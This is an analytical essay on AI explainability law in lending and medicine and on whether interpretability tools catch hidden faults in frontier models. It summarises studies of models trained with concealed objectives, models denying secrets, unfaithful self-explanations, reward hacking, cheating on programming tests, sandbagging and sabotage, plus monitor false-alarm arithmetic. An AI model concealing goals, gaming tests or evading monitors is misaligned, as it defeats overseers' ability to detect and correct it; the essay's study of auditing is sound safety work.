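Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a bank will have to disclose that it used AI in a decision affecting a customer, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

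Of the credit rules described here, Colorado's may have the best chance of reversing individual refusals, mainly because it lets customers see and correct their data. A customer who sees the wrong income listed can correct it without knowing anything about the model. If Colorado lenders start reversing more refusals, that would be good evidence that showing people their data helps, but weak evidence that explanation methods do, since a printout of the inputs might have worked just as well.

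The law compels much less explanation in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews whether a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and most makers of AI devices get them to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of an X-ray program has to provide evidence of how well it performs, but the FDA does not generally require the program to explain each result. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles that encourage makers to tell users how a device reaches its results when possible.

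US law does reward explainability in one case, where it can remove the need for FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, provided clinicians can review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images, such as chest X-ray software, cannot use this exemption.

The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasoning will catch the mistakes. The trials only weakly support this, and step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. A law can attach consequences to an explanation without making readers more likely to notice an error.

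### Twenty changes in a million notices

A legal duty to explain also distorts statistics on how often explanations lead to model changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenders send a million adverse action notices in a year and make 20 model changes because of what they learn from preparing them. An AI laboratory carries out 50 internal audits and changes a model after five of them. The laboratory's explanations would then appear 5,000 times as effective.

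| Invented case | What is counted | Model changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000,000 notices | 20 | 0.002% |
| The same refusals | 100 credit models | 20 | 20% |
| Audits by choice | 50 audits | 5 | 10% |
| Compulsory audits | 1,000 audits | 8 | 0.8% |

Most of this gap comes from counting notices rather than models. If the million notices came from 100 credit models and each change affected a different model, lenders changed 20 percent of their models, twice the laboratory's rate. Lenders don't send notices in order to revise their models, so it makes little sense to count each notice as a failed attempt.

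The last row shows how compulsory audits could produce more useful work in the laboratory even if a smaller share of them led to changes. When audits are voluntary, researchers mostly examine models that already look suspicious. If a law made them audit every intermediate version, most audits would find nothing, and the share leading to a change would fall from 10 percent to 0.8 percent, but the number of changes would rise from five to eight.

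The credit record also contains little evidence from the people who prepare explanations to satisfy a regulator. Only 8.8 percent of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had compliance as a goal. The low number of reversed refusals should not be read as the success rate of explanation methods in lending, because it mostly reflects how many notices the law requires.

Legal requirements can also make explanations more effective. A lender that must give reasons needs people and software to produce them, and it can use both to check the model before launch. A validator who can block a model is harder to ignore if supervisors expect the bank to have one. An interpretability team that exists only because executives find it useful has no such protection when money is short or a release is late. Under the 2026 bank guidance, supervisors will not criticise banks that depart from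 it, which weakens this protection, although banks may well keep the departments they built under the older framework.

### Whether a language model could meet the rules

All these rules assume that the company can find out why its system reached a decision. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that this assumption fails for large language models in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They examine six regulatory frameworks in the US, Europe and Asia and the use of AI in credit, trading and financial advice. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either real advances in interpretability or limits on the AI that financial companies may use.

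Their first argument is that exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute if every token counts as an input. A loan application of 2,000 tokens has 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 603 digits. But no rule described here requires exact Shapley values or one input per token. A lender could divide the application into ten parts, such as income, debts and employment, and run the model on all 1,024 combinations. The result would be coarser, but a notice that lists four reasons is also coarse. A more serious problem is that deleting parts of the application may produce an odd document that the model handles unpredictably.

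Guo and colleagues also point out that LIME can rank the reasons differently in two runs on the same input. This is a fair objection, but some other methods did much better in Blattner and Spiess's tests on credit models. Those tests do not show that the better methods would work on a language model.

Their best evidence concerns the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by Miles Turpin and colleagues, only one of 426 explanations for biased answers mentioned the source of the bias. In one test, the researchers arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, but their explanations gave other reasons. In a separate set of experiments, models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring, and their explanations mentioned this less than 2 percent of the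 time.

Those models are several generations old and the questions had nothing to do with loans, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a lender's system today. The general worry has held up better, since OpenAI found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. The law requires the reasons on a notice to be accurate, and a lender that copied them from a language model's own account could not assume that they were.

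The word "cannot" in the title is still too strong. A lender could have a language model extract facts from bank statements and payslips, then pass them to a glass-box model that makes the decision. The lender would have to check the extracted facts, but it could explain a refusal exactly. Guo and colleagues consider such hybrid designs among six counterarguments. A lender could also test a suspected reason by changing the stated income and running the application many times. This comes close to the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested for Dun & Bradstreet's customer.

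The paper's estimate of the harm also calls for caution. It cites more than $5 trillion in outstanding US consumer credit and a survey in which 72 percent of UK financial companies used AI, but neither figure measures how many lenders let a language model decide who gets a loan. Most of that credit involves ordinary scoring models, and lenders can often give accurate reasons for decisions made with them.

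The argument is therefore convincing for a narrower case, in which a language model reads the whole application and makes the decision by itself. A strict regulator could change what lenders do by prohibiting models that nobody can explain, even if nobody read the explanations. The CFPB's 2022 circular follows this logic. Better interpretability would then have commercial value, because it would let a lender use a model that the law would otherwise prohibit.

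### What frontier developers have to do

No comparable rule applies to the release of a frontier model. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Most leading laboratories have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, but Meta refused.

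Signatories to the code's safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Under the code, they should also give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, which can include its activations where appropriate. This is the closest frontier interpretability comes to having a legal role. An evaluator may use evidence from inside the model, and the result could count towards the judgement about risk, but a laboratory can reach that judgement on behavioural tests alone.

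The code also has limited legal weight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only formal harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the 2026 amendments, describes the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can demand information, run evaluations, require remedies and impose fines. These evaluations could examine a model's internals if the office had the staff and tools.

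California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require developers to examine a model's internal workings, either in general or as a condition of release.

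California's law could still make a voluntary promise binding. If a company writes in its framework that it will audit a model's internals before release, the state can penalise it for skipping the audit. A cautious legal department might therefore keep such promises out of the framework.

The California law may also discourage some investigations. The incidents a company must report include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Evidence from inside the model could help establish that it was being deceptive rather than mistaken, so a company that never looks for such evidence would have less to report. Lenders face a milder version of this problem. A lender that studies its model closely may find discrimination it would rather not know about, but it has to give reasons for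 its decisions whether or not it looks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped this ban. Even the original version did not require developers to look inside the model to judge that risk.

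Some federal proposals are stricter. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would forbid companies to deploy advanced models unless they took part in a government testing programme. Officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and could use the weights to run their own probes and steering experiments. The bill would not make release depend on any particular finding about the model's internals.

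Companies' own policies are no firmer on this point. Anthropic recommended after its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that such audits become standard before release, but a recommendation in a system card does not bind even Anthropic. For models that could automate a junior researcher's work, the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for an affirmative case that misaligned goals would not cause serious harm, but it did not specify what evidence the case should contain. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relied on monitoring a model's written reasoning as a first defence against deception, and further methods were still under study. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new evidence. That commitment might one day force it to use internal monitors, but other evidence could also meet the condition.

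None of these laws, proposals or policies requires a laboratory to show evidence from a model's internals before releasing it, or to stop a release because of such evidence. A bank's model validator has had weaker legal backing since April 2026, but still has more than an interpretability researcher does.

### How far compulsion should move the forecast

The law makes lenders send a large number of notices, which is a good reason not to apply the credit record's low rate of changed decisions to frontier laboratories. An audit that researchers choose to do should be more likely to change a development decision than a compulsory notice is to change a credit decision. The total number of changed development decisions is harder to predict, because a laboratory can do fewer audits. For release decisions, the lack of compulsion is a weak reason to expect fewer changes, because an internal finding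 can delay a model only if the company's leaders allow it.

Recent changes in the law make two useful tests possible. Banks could report how many models their validators sent back in the three years before April 2026 and the three years after, counting each model once and recording whether an explanation played a part. If the number fell sharply while the models stayed much the same, supervisory pressure was a large part of why validators sent models back, and voluntary audits at AI laboratories would look more fragile. In Colorado, a regulator could compare reversed refusals before and after January 2027 with those in a neighbouring state, separating reversals due to corrected data from those due to changes to a model.

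For frontier models, the most informative test would be a rule or a binding company promise that researchers examine the internals of every new model before release. Before each examination, an outside body would record what the company planned to do, and afterwards it would record what the company did. After a dozen releases, these records would show whether compulsory audits changed more decisions than voluntary ones or just produced more reports.

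## What kind of fault is being looked for

If a law made laboratories examine the internals of every new model, examiners would still have to decide what to look for. Lenders and hospitals usually have a fair idea. Their models typically go wrong by depending on an input that ought not to matter, such as a postcode that stands in for an applicant's race or a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. Someone who knows the field can recognise the mistake once an explanation reveals it. In a frontier model, the fault may be a hidden objective or misconduct that the model conceals. It may not show in any single answer, and no expert has a list of what it looks like inside the network.

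### Faults an expert can recognise

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

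A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. This is a clear example of a changed release decision, though the change came from a readable model rather than from any explanation of the network. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015 and showed that doctors could find and correct the asthma term in a glass-box model.

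Image models learn similar shortcuts. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models meant to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) summarises their work, in which they used saliency maps and image-generating networks to show that the models classified most images using areas outside the lungs. The way researchers assembled the data made such shortcuts likely. The summarising paper's own data, for example, combined 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of other pneumonias. Any difference between the two collections, medical or not, would have helped a model tell them apart.

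Heat maps were useful here, and a radiologist needs no training in machine learning to know that a COVID-19 detector should base its predictions on the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues already suspected shortcuts and went looking for them, so their success may not carry over to a developer who suspects nothing.

### When nobody has named the fault

Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 test of saliency maps on randomised networks, went on to study whether explanations help people find faults. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in a set of training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model trained on these pictures could sort the bare backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

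The researchers then compared the heat maps from 15 feature attribution methods with the map they would expect from a model that relied on the background. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical images. The methods did much worse with a different fault, wrong labels on a tenth of the training pictures. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

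Fifty-four people then played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. For the three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heat map for the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway. They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

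In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished suspected faults from unsuspected ones. They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after adding a hospital tag to every image from one age group. When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty model matched the tag's location fairly well, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from a sound model that ignored the tag also tended to highlight it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who relied on the maps could have raised a false alarm about the sound model.

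A developer who doesn't know about the tag may never look at an X-ray that contains one, so the researchers also compared the two models' maps on X-rays without the tag. They concluded that these maps gave no usable sign of the fault. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), but a developer who had no copy of the model without the fault to compare against could hardly know that the difference mattered.

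The same paper reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They judged dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
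| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. Unwarned participants became less keen on it when they saw an explanation, and the drop from 4 to 3 was statistically significant. So the explanations helped somewhat by making people hesitate, but they didn't give people enough reason to reject the model.

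The concept test, TCAV, resembles probing, one of the main tools of frontier interpretability. It trains a simple classifier on a network's activations to recognise a concept the user has chosen, such as a hospital tag, and then measures how strongly that concept affects the output. TCAV worked best of the methods in the study, but the user has to think of the fault beforehand.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism. It proposes a way to score every type of explanation method on shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and argues that some methods may be able to detect them. Both papers could be right, because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut without people noticing it. The same gap between evidence and conclusion appears in tests on language models.

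### How Marks and colleagues hid an objective

A language model with a bad motive can still give good answers for as long as they serve that motive. A model can also give a false answer that it internally represents as false, and the answer alone isn't enough to distinguish this from an honest mistake. Frontier laboratories worry most about these faults, and researchers study them mainly by deliberately introducing them into models.

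Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into every recipe. They trained it on invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit only 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 habits.

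Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

| Team | What it could use | Found the objective? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Features related to biases in reward models |
| One team | Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no sparse autoencoder | Yes | Writing the start of the model's reply, in the form of a private note about what not to mention |
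| One team | Ordinary access, like a paying customer's | No | None |

Two teams found the fault quickly using sparse autoencoders, a success for internal methods because nobody had told the teams what to look for. But the third team succeeded without them, so the contest is weaker evidence that investigators need to look at activations than that they need more access than a customer has. When the researchers later compared eight techniques, already knowing the answer, sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data did best. Keyword searches of the data worked only for people who knew which words to try.

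The sparse autoencoders also benefited from their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which AI agents found the objective with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional documents, but failed with one trained on other text. They worry that a sparse autoencoder may partly work as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. Outside such experiments, developers can seldom count on their training data to include a document that describes the fault.

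### The same model, investigated by agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a new sparse autoencoder on general text without the fictional documents. The natural language autoencoder still began as a copy of the faulty model, as it would in a real audit, so it contained some indirect information about the documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the 2025 contest.

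Earlier tools had not worked reliably without access to training data, but the agents succeeded with only this autoencoder and conversation. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the odd ingredient and ran the autoencoder over the reply. The resulting texts described the habit as a known bias of reward models. They sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

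The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the earliest data, because they could find the fictional documents almost at once with a query such as "reward model". The new sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It revealed features for single habits but not for the idea that connected them.

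An AI judge scored the agents' reports, and the researchers had changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the judge had undervalued such evidence under the old instructions, and the researchers checked its scores against 22 reports they had graded by hand. But because the instructions changed, these success rates can't be fairly compared with earlier ones.

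### Internal tools against well-chosen prompts

Testing a tool on only one faulty model can make the tool look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 faulty models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with one of 14 faults, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each fault into the model in two ways, with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

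An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the fault. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, without access to the target's internals. These prompts drew less guarded responses, for example by having the target continue raw text outside a conversation (58.0 percent) or write the user's next message (53.2 percent). Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

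| How the researchers planted the fault | Training against confession | Average effect of five internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Internal tools helped where the fault was easiest to find and slightly hurt where the model concealed it best. Their supporters would hope for the opposite, since concealment is the main reason for looking inside a model. But on the hardest models, those in the last row, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

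Interpretability tools helped much more in some cases than they did on average. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, conversation alone exposed the fault in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but the best prompting tools exposed the fault in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder produced a strong clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Adebayo's participants had likewise seen a heat map highlight the background and still recommended the model. In both cases the tool had revealed the fault, but the investigators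 hadn't thought of it.

Internal tools do better when investigators start with most of the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model behaved as though it knew the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, started with this information and only had to choose between male and female. Internal methods consistently improved its guesses. Even so, the most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it.

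Conversation can also reveal faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In tests of Claude 4, it also found what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which long conversations drift into mystical language.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

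Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on data that contains little besides examples of that fault. This may leave unusually clear traces. A fault that develops naturally comes from millions of varied examples, and its traces could be much fainter.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a fault matters. They gave small models one of three harmless faults: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that, within each group, the models showed the fault about equally often. They then tried to reveal the fault with an activation oracle.

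Across the models trained directly, the oracle succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on average. It succeeded 10.8 percent of the time when the researchers worked the fault into part of a model's original training, as a natural fault might arise, and 16.3 percent of the time when fresh models learned the fault by imitating the answers of faulty ones. The strongest results generally required a copy of the model from before the fault existed. A laboratory keeps earlier versions of its own models, but it may not know which of them are free of the fault.

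These models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is a poor proxy for deception. Larger models may represent a fault more clearly. The experiment is still a good reason to treat success on planted faults as an upper estimate, because the models behaved alike and differed mainly in how they had acquired the fault.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, rather than planting it, and then changed the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The names misled the model, and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made that mistake only once in 30 attempts.

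The researchers built a prediction test from thousands of such investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the target model. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two main target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

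The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. While a planted fault often shows up as something that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, a natural one tends to be an ordinary part of the prompt with too much influence. A list of what the model represents won't distinguish that part from the rest.

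This is the strongest evidence against internal tools in this area, partly because three of the four researchers had also helped develop natural language autoencoders. It counts against the tools even for suspected faults, since the predictor had already been given a hypothesis, right or wrong. But the test covers only causes that someone can check by editing the prompt, without looking inside the model. It also excluded steering and other interventions, because those come close to running the experiment itself. The prediction test bears only indirectly on other kinds of question, such as whether a model secretly recognised that it was being tested.

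Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the four best-known case studies of natural language autoencoders, including the one that traced Claude's stray Russian replies to faulty training data. They report that in each case Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An investigator would still need to confirm the guess, and may have several to choose from. But the finding weakens the case studies as evidence that anyone needed to read the model's internals to find the fault.

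### Rare faults and false alarms

Planted-fault tests are also unrealistic because the fault is nearly always there. In use, serious misconduct may be very rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 involves it, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of those conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, the monitor would produce the following alarms.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
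|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of bad cases, *s* the share of them that the monitor catches and *f* its rate of false alarms:

share of alarms that are real = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Better detection hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every bad conversation would be wrong in 99 percent of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent. A more practical solution is to check each alarm again by another method. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45 percent are real. However, two monitors that read the same activations are unlikely to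 make unrelated mistakes.

This problem is much smaller in a one-off audit of a model before release. The auditors have one model and perhaps a handful of suspicious findings, so they can spend days on each. A fault in the model itself should also affect many answers, so the auditors can predict its effects in new situations and check whether they occur. False alarms on a running monitor may block innocent users or take up reviewers' time thousands of times a day, while a false alarm in an audit creates some extra work.

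The starting odds may differ too, although nobody knows them. If one new model in ten had a hidden objective, 91 percent of alarms from an audit with the same error rates would be correct. If one in a hundred had a hidden objective, only 48 percent would be. These figures apply to an audit that runs a single test. An auditor who searches thousands of features for something suspicious has thousands of chances to find it by accident. The apparent signs of emotion in the dead salmon arose the same way.

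Almost no experiment has measured false alarms in audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an AI agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, along with two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but with only five models, the detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A team would have to clear 59 harmless models in a row to show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5 percent.

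### A difficulty both fields share

People using heat maps and agents using sparse autoencoders were looking for different kinds of fault, but both had evidence of a fault and failed to work out what it meant. This makes Adebayo's experiments more relevant to frontier models than the larger and better-known trials with clinicians, who mostly had to judge a diagnosis rather than the model behind it.

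The resemblance has limits. Adebayo's participants saw a few pictures and could not ask the model anything, whereas an auditor can follow up a vague suspicion with hundreds of questions. Users of a natural language autoencoder also don't have to supply a list of concepts, so its output can include an idea that nobody had thought of, as happened with the fictional Oxford study. Investigators in planted-fault tests generally know that something is wrong, even if they don't know what, which puts them between the participants who were warned and those who weren't.

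The difficulty matters less for repairs, because odd behaviour usually starts the search, as the stray Russian replies did, and gives developers a definite question. It matters a great deal when a laboratory wants to know before release whether anything at all is wrong with a model that behaves well. The older experiments apply almost directly to that case, and they give a reason to expect that interpretability will change few decisions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a related warning from a contest in which one team tried to find out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Several internal methods looked promising, but only after the contest, when the researchers already knew which models those were.

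A direct test would use a warning like Adebayo's. Researchers would give auditors a mix of faulty and sound models. They would tell one group the exact fault to check for, tell a second only that some models have faults, and only ask a third for a routine review. Half of each group would have tools for inspecting the models' internals. The older result would carry over to frontier models if the tools helped only the auditors who knew the fault, but not if they helped the third group as much without raising many false alarms.

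Researchers could plant the same fault in both kinds of model. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule over ten named fields, much like a simple credit model, so the researchers know which fields matter. A study could plant a forbidden proxy for race in one of these language models and in an ordinary credit model, then give auditors tools for inspecting the language model's internals and Shapley values for the credit model. The language model would have to learn the fault through realistic training, since the usual quick methods seem to make faults too easy to find.

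## How much weight the credit and medical record deserves

A forecaster could start with the rate at which explanations changed decisions in credit and medicine, then adjust it for the five differences between the settings. But that rate depends on which older cases the forecaster counts.

### Choosing the older cases

An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can depend on which class a person uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. When Anthropic's researchers audit a new version of Claude, they are interpreting a finished model, as hospitals do with heat maps. They are also debugging their own company's product, as a lender's engineers do, and inspecting it before release, as a bank's validators do.

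The evidence from these classes is mixed. When a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, explanations recovered only about two of those points. But 26 of 34 practitioners, many of them debugging a model, said that explanation methods had helped. Neither figure measures how often explanations changed decisions, but a forecaster who started from the clinician result would expect interpretability to change much less than one who started from the practitioner result.

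Calling the forecast a personal judgement doesn't avoid the reference class problem. People usually associate the problem with frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within some class, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations have their own versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many probabilities at once, as a lender does, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasting what frontier interpretability will change is much closer to an individual case.

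The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested looking at the statistics for several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting an Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman*, 2023). The statistics disagree here, so the forecaster needs to know why explanations changed so little in some of the older settings.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

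Auditing a frontier model is too different from refusing a loan or reading a chest X-ray to count as another case of the same kind, so the forecast has to rely partly on analogy. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book by the philosopher Paul Bartha, Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than statistical ones. People typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough to make stronger arguments.

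An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share a further feature. More similarities do not always make the argument stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on early Mars than on Mars today.

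The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one. She also rejected an analogy if the second case was known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the first. Bartha's later account similarly requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case.

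The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's causal condition too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. But his list was long, and the two phenomena matched on every item he could check. Credit and medicine already differ from frontier AI in at least five ways, so a forecaster who relies on them needs some account of causes.

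The record in credit and medicine may be disappointing because explanation methods were unreliable on complicated models. Frontier interpretability has much of the same weakness, since natural language autoencoders produce made-up details and random networks can yield plausible findings. The record may also be disappointing because clinicians and applicants could do little with even a correct explanation. This is much less of a problem for researchers who can have a model retrained. Although the shared name "interpretability" is not evidence, the older record supports a pessimistic forecast to the extent that unreliable methods caused the disappointment.

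### Adjusting for known differences

Statisticians have a more exact way to carry a result from one setting to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works for each age group. Researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, they can keep the results for each age group and reweight them:

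*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here do(*x*) means that researchers give the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 10 percent of people under 50 and 30 percent of people 50 or older. If 30 percent of people in Los Angeles are in the older group, the treatment cures 16 percent of people there. If 60 percent of people in New York are in the older group, it cures 22 percent.

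The method fails if researchers reweight by the wrong feature. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is related to age but does not affect the treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages younger but the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error.

A forecaster could treat the different kinds of people who read explanations like the age groups. If explanations change the decisions of engineers, and of reviewers who handle single cases, as often at a bank as at an AI laboratory, the forecaster can take each group's rate from the older record and weight it by that group's share of readers at the laboratory. But job title may be like language skill. A bank's engineers can act on an explanation because they control the model, and their rate would not carry over to researchers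 who study a model but have no say in its training.

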